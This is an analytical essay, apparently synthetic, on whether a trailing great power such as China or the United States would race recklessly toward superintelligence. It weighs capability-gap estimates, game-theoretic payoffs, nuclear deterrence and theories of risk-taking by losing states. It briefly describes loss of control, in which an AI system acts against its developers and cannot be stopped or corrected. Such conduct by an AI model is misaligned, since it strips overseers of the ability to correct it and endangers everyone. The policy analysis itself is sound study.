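# Would a trailing great power race recklessly toward superintelligence?

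## What the question asks and where the race stands

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. No system yet fits that description, but the term is now in official use. NIST, the American standards agency, lists guidance on incident response in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. Some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. A state that expected this and thought it was losing would have a strong motive to act, and writers have argued since about 2024 over what it would do.

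Other countries have a stake in the answer because some ways of catching up endanger everyone. The most commonly cited danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A superintelligence that escaped control in one country would also endanger others, so a state that rushes for fear of its rival may cause a disaster that harms both.

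### Behind, and reckless

The trailing power is the great power that believes it is behind in building advanced AI. The definition depends on belief because governments act on what they think is true. A state that thinks it is behind has a strong reason to take risks, even if it is actually ahead, while a state that is behind without knowing it has no new reason to take them.

China is usually seen as the trailing power, but events in July 2026 showed how quickly Americans could come to see their own country that way. On July 16 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced a model named Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according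 to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Within a week of the Axios story, the British and American governments' testing bodies published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose on the target. The best American models reached it 20 times on average. Officials could have reached opposite conclusions about the American lead that month, depending on whether they read only the news or only the hacking tests.

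A trailing power is reckless if it accepts a risk of shared catastrophe, such as loss of control of AI or a war between nuclear powers, that it would refuse if it were level or ahead. This definition is stricter than "dangerous" because every developer of advanced AI runs some danger. Suppose a government's advisers put the chance of losing control of a new system at one in twenty unless the developers spend another year on tests. The government is reckless by this definition if it would wait when ahead but proceed when behind. If it would proceed from any position, it has a high tolerance for danger, but the race does not explain its choice.

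An honest mistake about the size of the risk does not count as recklessness. A harder case is a government that talks itself into a low estimate because it is behind. It never knowingly accepts the extra danger, but falling behind still caused that danger, so it seems right to count this as recklessness too.

The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the same government leading and trailing at the same time. The evidence is therefore indirect. It consists of what a state did before and after it came to think it was losing, the reasons its officials gave, and how states behaved in earlier contests.

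A trailing power has six broad courses open to it:

- It can cut corners, which means skipping or shortening safety work to move faster, at a higher risk of catastrophe.
- It can steal or copy. Theft would aim at the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever holds them can run it. Copying can work through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce some of its abilities.
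- It can sabotage the leader's projects or launch a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage and not to answer an imminent assault.
- It can follow at a distance, letting the leader pay for discovery and copying the result soon after.
- It can bargain, trading its own restraint for the leader's or for a share of the benefits, and the summit diplomacy of 2026 gave the two presidents an occasion to try.
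- It can concede, and stop competing for the lead.

A state can combine several of these, for example by stealing weights while it negotiates. Some are more dangerous than others. Cutting corners directly raises the risk of losing control, and an attack raises the risk of war. The effect of theft is less clear, because stolen weights might keep a state from dangerously rushing to build its own model, or they might give a powerful system to people who have not learned to manage it.

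### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of such a race. In both, each state either restrains itself or races. The numbers rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

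| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets the United States 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking its word even when it is certain the other will keep its own. The two states would have to change the payoffs to escape this outcome, for instance with a penalty for cheating that is larger than the gain from it.

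In the trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint, and races only for fear that the other will.

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth less than mutual restraint, possibly because the winner of a hurried race could lose control of what it built. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by leaving it, although mutual racing is also stable.

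Which of the two results follows depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Let *q* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back, and treat the numbers in the table as amounts, not only as ranks. Restraint is then worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is the better choice when *q* is above one half. If holding back while the rival races is far worse than the table assumes, say −8 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A state can therefore sincerely prefer restraint and still race, if it fears coming second enough and is not almost sure that its rival will hold back.

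So the two games differ in whether a state would rather win alone or have both sides hold back. The two governments may have different preferences. If one has those of the prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and the other will race in response even if it would prefer that both hold back. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) blamed distrust for the danger, which fits the trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back. Both tables also treat the players as equals, although a trailing power by definition believes it is behind.

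Writers on the question since 2024 fall roughly into three camps. One holds that a reckless race is unavoidable. Another proposes that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The third camp, the sceptics, holds that governments fear losing control of AI as much as they fear a rival.

### The gap in months

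A lead in AI is usually measured by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model today. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this with an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and then on a newer one in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), calculated figures for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* More recent numbers come from the press. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could widen.

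| Estimate | Date | Basis | China behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Each country's best models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's data, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests | about 2 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests | about 6 months |
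| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | about 5 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | October 2026 | Expert judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Press analysis | up to 9 months, as a warning |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On an unpublished CAISI test that involved rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent, and on hacking challenges they were 32 and 71. A developer can tune a model to well-known public tests, and their questions can leak into its training data. CAISI committed to its nine tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. CAISI is part of the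 US government, one of the competitors, which is a reason for some caution about its results. Still, Epoch's independent average for the gap differs from CAISI's figure for DeepSeek by only a month.

CAISI uses a method from school examinations to convert scores into a gap in months between American and Chinese models. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. It assumes the probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A strong model's ability is therefore easier to estimate from hard tasks than from easy ones. CAISI estimated θ for 35 models, drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese ones, and compared the dates at which the two lines reached the same ability.

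The gap looks smaller in percentages, and the estimates differ. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Stanford University's AI Index. China Daily cited Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in the autumn. None of these percentages can be converted into months, because the scores of two models converge as both approach the top of a test, even if the follower is still as many months behind.

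The gap also depends on when it is measured, since a Chinese lab looks closest in the week it releases a model. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis ranking in July but ninth by the middle of September, after new American models had come out. The figures from CAISI and Epoch are also several months old. A newer comparison by Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, so the gap may be narrower than the earlier average of seven months, but this comparison is only a rough proxy.

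All these estimates are backward-looking, but a trailing power will care more about how long it will take to match what the leader has now. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026. On the trends of the two fastest Chinese labs, a Chinese model would match it in late December 2026, almost nine months after its launch. On the trend for China as a whole, the wait would be 11 months. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since February. Public tests cannot show what the leader keeps in-house, so a trailing power has to guess at part of the gap, and it may guess high if it is frightened.

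I think a lag of roughly four to eight months on broad tests best fits the evidence from the first half of 2026, though the figures don't support a single number.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in chips is much wider. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes China's "large and growing deficit in computing power" to American export controls. Chinese experts do not dispute the weakness. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that the country still had to catch up in high-end chips.

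Epoch AI, whose data end in December 2025, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, some 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch labels both numbers speculative, and the ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about four times as many operations as Qwen3-Max. Investment figures also suggest an American lead. Caixin Global put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

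Yet computing power has not been a good predictor of model quality. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training computation. It scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147, a difference within the margin of error. scaling01 suggests that catching up may be easier than leading because the leader has already shown which direction works. So far, a large deficit in chips has left China only months behind.

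Having fewer chips could become a bigger disadvantage later, because chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once, and how fast. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with more chips will in effect have more researchers. But Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

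The two countries may also be running different races. According to Gul, American labs aim at general intelligence, while China cares more about practical uses and about spreading AI through its economy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress, draws a similar contrast between an American bet on superior hardware and a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment. A government that expects everything to depend on the first superintelligence could be alarmed by a two-month gap, while one that judges itself by factories and robots may not feel that it is trailing even if its best model is eight months behind.

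## Whether second place would be intolerable

A government that is falling behind in AI has reason to gamble only if it believes that coming second would be a disaster. Writers who consider a reckless race unavoidable expect both governments to believe this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to reach superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Leaders in Washington and Beijing will come to believe this.
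3. They will fear defeat more than they fear losing control of AI.
4. Neither can trust the other's promise to hold back.
5. The trailing side will therefore race, whatever the danger.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Leaders who expected only an ordinary military advantage, such as better aircraft provide, would have little reason to take an extreme risk for it.

The first premise sets a high bar. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough. Mateusz, who wrote on the subject for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States failed despite being far more powerful.

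### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay, Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what this would do to a rival, he points to the 1991 Gulf War, when he says the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

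He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. China's leaders had not yet grasped the stakes when he wrote, but he expected them to as AI began to automate software engineering and earn enormous revenues. They would then try to build more power plants and data centres than the United States, and to steal its algorithms. He does not think a treaty would last, because either side could break it and rush to superintelligence.

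Aschenbrenner is more concerned with a close contest than with the psychology of the trailing side. If the United States led by only two months, he writes, it would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", with no time to slow down for safety. In his account, a narrow gap makes the leader reckless too. He wants a lead of about two years so that the country could use some of that time to make its systems safe. He says mainly that a trailing China might overtake the United States by taking less care, and he admits that he does not know what its leadership intends.

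*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes three dangers of racing: the country that races may lose, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of what the winner builds. The paper also doubts Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires China to refrain from attacking while the United States builds superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. These are good reasons to think racing is unwise, but they do not show that a frightened government would refrain from it. In Rendall and colleagues' view, China does not yet appear to be racing, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race takes hold.

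### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

An advantage over China or the United States is decisive only if it neutralizes their nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to do this. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, to include superintelligence as well.

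Fearon argues that even a much stronger enemy cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed state, because that state can destroy the enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet thousands of extra American warheads have not made an invasion possible or given the United States much power to stop the North's weapons programme. If a gap that wide does not produce domination, Fearon reasons, neither would a gap that came from AI-driven economic growth. To make domination possible, superintelligence would have to give its owner either a strike that destroyed the enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence.

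A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and human or automated actions would have to work as planned, and small failure rates compound. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since a real plan would include backups. The defender can also add decoys, or put missile submarines in large lakes where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow.

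Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm tracking sensors. Even if a defence stopped every missile, an enemy could deliver its bombs another way. Drug smugglers move huge volumes past border guards, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could bring in small nuclear devices by the same routes. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

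A government cannot test a disarming strike on a real enemy, so it would have to rely on simulations built on many assumptions. AI might improve the simulations, but the government would struggle to tell whether it had. If the government launched a strike, it would be risking its own cities on an untested estimate of the chance of success.

Fearon makes some important exceptions. He has no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of enemy leaders or officers, though he regards that as fanciful. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its rival than survival does, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. His reassurance also depends on the trailing state having forces that would survive a first strike. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it would have more reason to fear second place.

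Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take the opposite view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay defending MAIM. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and that this speed would matter more than any single weapon. If they are right, a rival might still be working on a defence against one weapon when the next arrived.

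The disagreement is mostly about whether countermeasures can keep pace with new weapons. Many of Fearon's countermeasures are simple, and a worried state could adopt them before its rival had superintelligence. New weapons need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Faster research shortens only part of that work, and it does not let anyone rehearse the strike. Fearon therefore has the stronger case if the lead is only months. His case is weaker if the lead is many years and backed by automated factories, because nobody can say what weapons they would produce.

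### Whether a lead would last

A lead of many years is unlikely if rivals can copy each advance soon after it appears. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that they can, because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does more computation before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

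Some technologies leak much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills learned only on the job, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers. But AI also depends on chips, and China is still short of them. A leader can also slow the leak by keeping its best models in-house for longer than the two months or so that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

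The larger the gap needed for a decisive advantage, the longer a leader must stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to expect that, at some level, being one level ahead will be enough to defeat any rival. It may instead take something like level 30 against level 15, and a leader would struggle to get that far ahead if rivals stole its models or sabotaged its data centres.

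By Aschenbrenner's figures, a century of military progress would take a decade, which averages ten years of progress per year. At that pace, a lead of two to three years would produce a technological gap like that of the Gulf War. China's recent lag of roughly four to eight months would amount to roughly three to seven years of military progress, which is serious but well short of the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Aschenbrenner does say that a lead of months might be enough, but only if AI improves itself very rapidly.

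The case that second place would be intolerable depends mostly on the possibility of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. The first country to start might turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument in reply to critics who point out how close the two countries are. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last. They expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity, and they think a follower would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves, unless the growth was exponential. Neither side can settle the point because nobody has yet observed a full recursion, though Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the work AI agents do for AI developers.

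Even a fast recursion might not give any state a decisive advantage. A state has to control an AI system to dominate others with it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the risk of losing control rises when AI systems rapidly build better ones. Fast recursion is therefore the process that could most plausibly make a short lead decisive, but also one of the most likely to cost the leader control of its AI and, with it, any advantage.

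### Races with and without a finish line

The word "race" suggests a contest with a finish line. Prasad and Welch called such contests definite in *AI Race*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new. In a marathon, a runner who leads for an hour and then falls back has gained nothing, and nobody can reverse the result afterwards. They called the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 indefinite. Either country could build more battleships the next year, so no lead was final, but each cared about its position throughout.

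Coming second is much easier to bear if the contest has no end. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI contest has none, and that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, permanently crippling it or threatening it with annihilation. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the analyst Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that it mattered a great deal who had the bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The harm of coming second thus depends partly on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival.

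Prasad and Welch drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a finish line. They argued that if position matters at every moment, the United States must always stay ahead, because China might use even a brief period of parity to attack Taiwan. They worried about "temporal claustrophobia", the feeling that leaders must act now or never because they expect their country to weaken. An endless contest therefore still puts pressure on the side that is behind. A government that expects to fall further behind may decide that waiting is worse than risking catastrophe now, while one that expects to catch up next year has little reason to take that risk.

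### If the advantage is an illusion

Leaders who mistakenly believed that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage could still race recklessly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs and expectations about AI matter more for stability than the facts. A government could attack first because it thought its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if Fearon is right that such a strike would fail.

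Mateusz considers what would follow if the United States pursued a decisive advantage it could not achieve. Both countries might make steady progress in military AI without either pulling ahead, which would leave them in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and more destructive weapons. Or the United States might become strong enough to win a war, at great cost, but still be unable to dictate terms. In either case, a trailing power that had cut corners because it feared domination would have risked catastrophe to avoid something that was not going to happen.

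The evidence that leaders already hold the belief is mixed. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Arbel and Tokson. But Washington has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would decide everything would be very unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

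Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. That may be true of analysts but not of the leaders they advise. Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes leaders careless about loss of control. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

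Talk of a race can also spread the belief that second place would be intolerable. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then has a reason to invest more. Arbel and Tokson fear that policymakers may thereby create the race they describe. Fearon suggests that states make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy. That would make second place safer, and it might reassure a nervous government more than an argument about how quickly AI knowledge spreads.

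### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the advocates of racing their main assumptions, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would defeat its own purpose.

If an American project threatened to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before the project was complete. If American security were too good for China to keep up by stealing the work, China would have fewer alternatives to an attack. China might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

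The United States would also have to keep control of the superintelligence it built. Gradual progress would give rivals time to respond, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. Even a system that obeyed its owners would be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower Congress and the courts.

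Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With *q* again as the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing 1 + *q*, so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers, therefore holds that imperfect verification would be enough.

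The threshold is that low only because holding back alone is just one point worse than mutual racing. Yet Katzke and Futerman also say that a state concerned with survival ranks being at a rival's mercy among the worst outcomes. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 11/19, or 58 per cent.

So they accept that the advantage is real and that leaders will know it, but deny the fourth premise, that neither side can trust the other to hold back. They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide, and because neither side would want to cheat if it trusted the other. They concede much of the claim that leaders fear defeat more than loss of control. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will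 build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. They predict that the United States would build. By the same logic, a government that saw a 90 per cent chance of its rival building would accept a risk of losing control of almost 90 per cent. But the example assumes that the United States is about to succeed. A state well behind would be accepting the danger for only a chance of getting there first.

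The reply therefore does not apply to a trailing power that can see the leader racing. Katzke and Futerman themselves value racing at 1 and holding back at 0 in that case. Their warning about war even assumes that the trailing side would find second place intolerable, since otherwise it would have no reason to attack. They give the leader a good reason not to start racing and both sides a good reason to negotiate early, but they give little reason to expect restraint from a state that thinks it is already losing.

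Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. They lower the value of mutual racing because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage is doubtful.

| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the advantage |
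|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the other side does. Strictly, that is correct, because if its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back would therefore lower a state's expected payoff unless it were certain that its rival would hold back too.

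Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. A trailing power may have less of that influence, since a leader already racing might read its restraint as weakness. They also mention that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory. If both governments agreed, mutual racing would fall below 0 in the table, and holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was racing. But it is hard to imagine a government preferring to lose while it still sees some chance of winning.

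## Why a state that is losing might take larger risks

Whether a government that still sees some chance of winning will gamble on it depends on how much the gamble would improve its odds, how likely the gamble is to end in catastrophe, and how much worse catastrophe would be than ordinary defeat. Political scientists offer three explanations of why a losing state might accept risks that it would refuse when ahead. Any defeat may ruin its ruler, its leaders may be unable to accept a loss, or they may expect their chances to get worse. All three look like desperation from outside, but each implies that different governments are dangerous.

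### The arithmetic of a gamble

Suppose a trailing power can concede or gamble. If it concedes, it still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, because the leader might stumble. If it gambles, perhaps by skipping a year of safety tests, its chance of winning rises to 25 per cent, but it runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

| | Winning | Losing | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 10% | 90% | 0% |
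| Gamble | 25% | 60% | 15% |

Suppose losing is worth 0, winning is worth 100, and catastrophe is worth *C*. Conceding is then worth 10 and gambling is worth 25 + 0.15*C*, so gambling is better only if *C* is above −100. Compared with conceding, gambling raises the chances of victory and catastrophe by 15 percentage points each and lowers the chance of ordinary defeat by 30. It is therefore worth doing only if victory is further above defeat than catastrophe is below it.

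If catastrophe means a nuclear war or the loss of control of a superintelligence, most citizens would presumably rate it far below −100. If they rate it at −1,000, the gamble is worth −125, and the country should concede even though it dislikes second place. A state that gambles anyway must be using different values or odds.

### Rulers who lose either way

The leader who makes the decision may value the outcomes differently from the country. Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky course because the expected loss is already so bad for the decision-maker that a worse result would hurt them little more. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace the problem to how citizens judge their leaders. A head of government knows much more than the public about whether a foreign war is wise. Since the public cannot check the leader's reasons, it has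 to judge by the result, and sometimes removes a leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who would lose office by stopping has a reason to continue, even if a well-informed public would want to stop.

Suppose the ruler in the example expects to be executed after either ordinary defeat or catastrophe, and cares about nothing else. Both outcomes are then worth 0 to the ruler, so gambling is worth 25 and conceding 10. The same gamble is worth −125 to the country. A ruler who is less selfish or faces a milder punishment may still gamble against the country's interest. If ordinary defeat means prison, which the ruler values at −300, victory is 400 points better than defeat, and the ruler prefers gambling to conceding as long as they value catastrophe above −700. Formal models of AI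 races usually leave out this conflict of interest because they treat each state as a single player.

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, asked which rulers are in this position by comparing what happened to the leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after a war. In mixed regimes, several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it. Only their leaders were likely to lose office and then suffer exile, prison or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous. They had little reason to settle for moderate terms, and wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more people on both sides. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans expects democratic leaders to leave a losing war quickly to appease the public, and autocrats to do so before their enemies at home overthrow them.

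Goemans' findings weaken the theory's case for predicting a reckless AI race. The United States is a democracy, and China is much closer to a dictatorship than to a mixed regime, so the findings suggest that both would cut their losses. The wars he studied also threatened rulers more directly than losing a technology race would. An American president who let China take the lead in AI might lose an election but would be very unlikely to go to prison for it. Downs and Rocke's version requires only the loss of office, so it might apply to a president who had staked a career on winning.

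The theory becomes more relevant if a ruler believes that the rival would use superintelligence to overthrow the regime, because coming second would then threaten the ruler personally. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) found that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when the punishment for losing office is milder. A leading state that talked about regime change would therefore give its rival's rulers a reason to take larger risks.

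### Choosing among losses

Prospect theory suggests that a losing state might take larger risks even when its ruler's interests match the country's. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory in 1979 to explain why people's choices depart from calculations of expected value. They found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains but seek it when choosing among losses. In one of their experiments, 80 per cent of subjects preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, although its average loss of 3,200 was larger than the certain loss of 3,000.

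Whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point a person measures from. In the example, suppose the country values catastrophe at −200, so that conceding has an expected value of 10 and gambling has one of −5. A leader who thinks of first place as the country's own will measure from there, so winning is no change, losing is a loss of 100, and catastrophe is a loss of 300. Prospect theory assumes that each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. If, for illustration, pain equals the square root of the loss, the two losses feel like 10 and about 17.3. The expected pain is then 9 from conceding and about 8.6 from gambling, so the leader gambles.

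A leader who has already accepted second place faces the same odds but sees a possible gain of 100 and a possible loss of 200. This leader concedes, because on the same curve conceding is worth 1 and gambling is worth about 0.4, or less if losses weigh more than equal gains, as they usually do.

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, suggests that if the theory holds for states, leaders would take more risks to keep a position than to improve it. After a setback, they would be slow to accept the loss and would take excessive risks to reverse it. *Hawkish Biases*, a survey of errors of judgement in conflict, lists a reluctance to settle and longer conflicts as the main effects of this tendency. Rose McDermott applied the theory to Jimmy Carter's decision in 1980 to attempt a dangerous rescue of the American hostages in Iran, when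 both his presidency and his country's standing were suffering.

If the theory is right, the United States might be more dangerous than China as the trailing power. Americans are used to leading in AI, so they would probably experience second place as a loss, while Chinese leaders could see it as their starting point. But Levy warns that people sometimes measure losses against what they hope for or expect, so a Chinese leader who expected to be first by now might feel the same loss.

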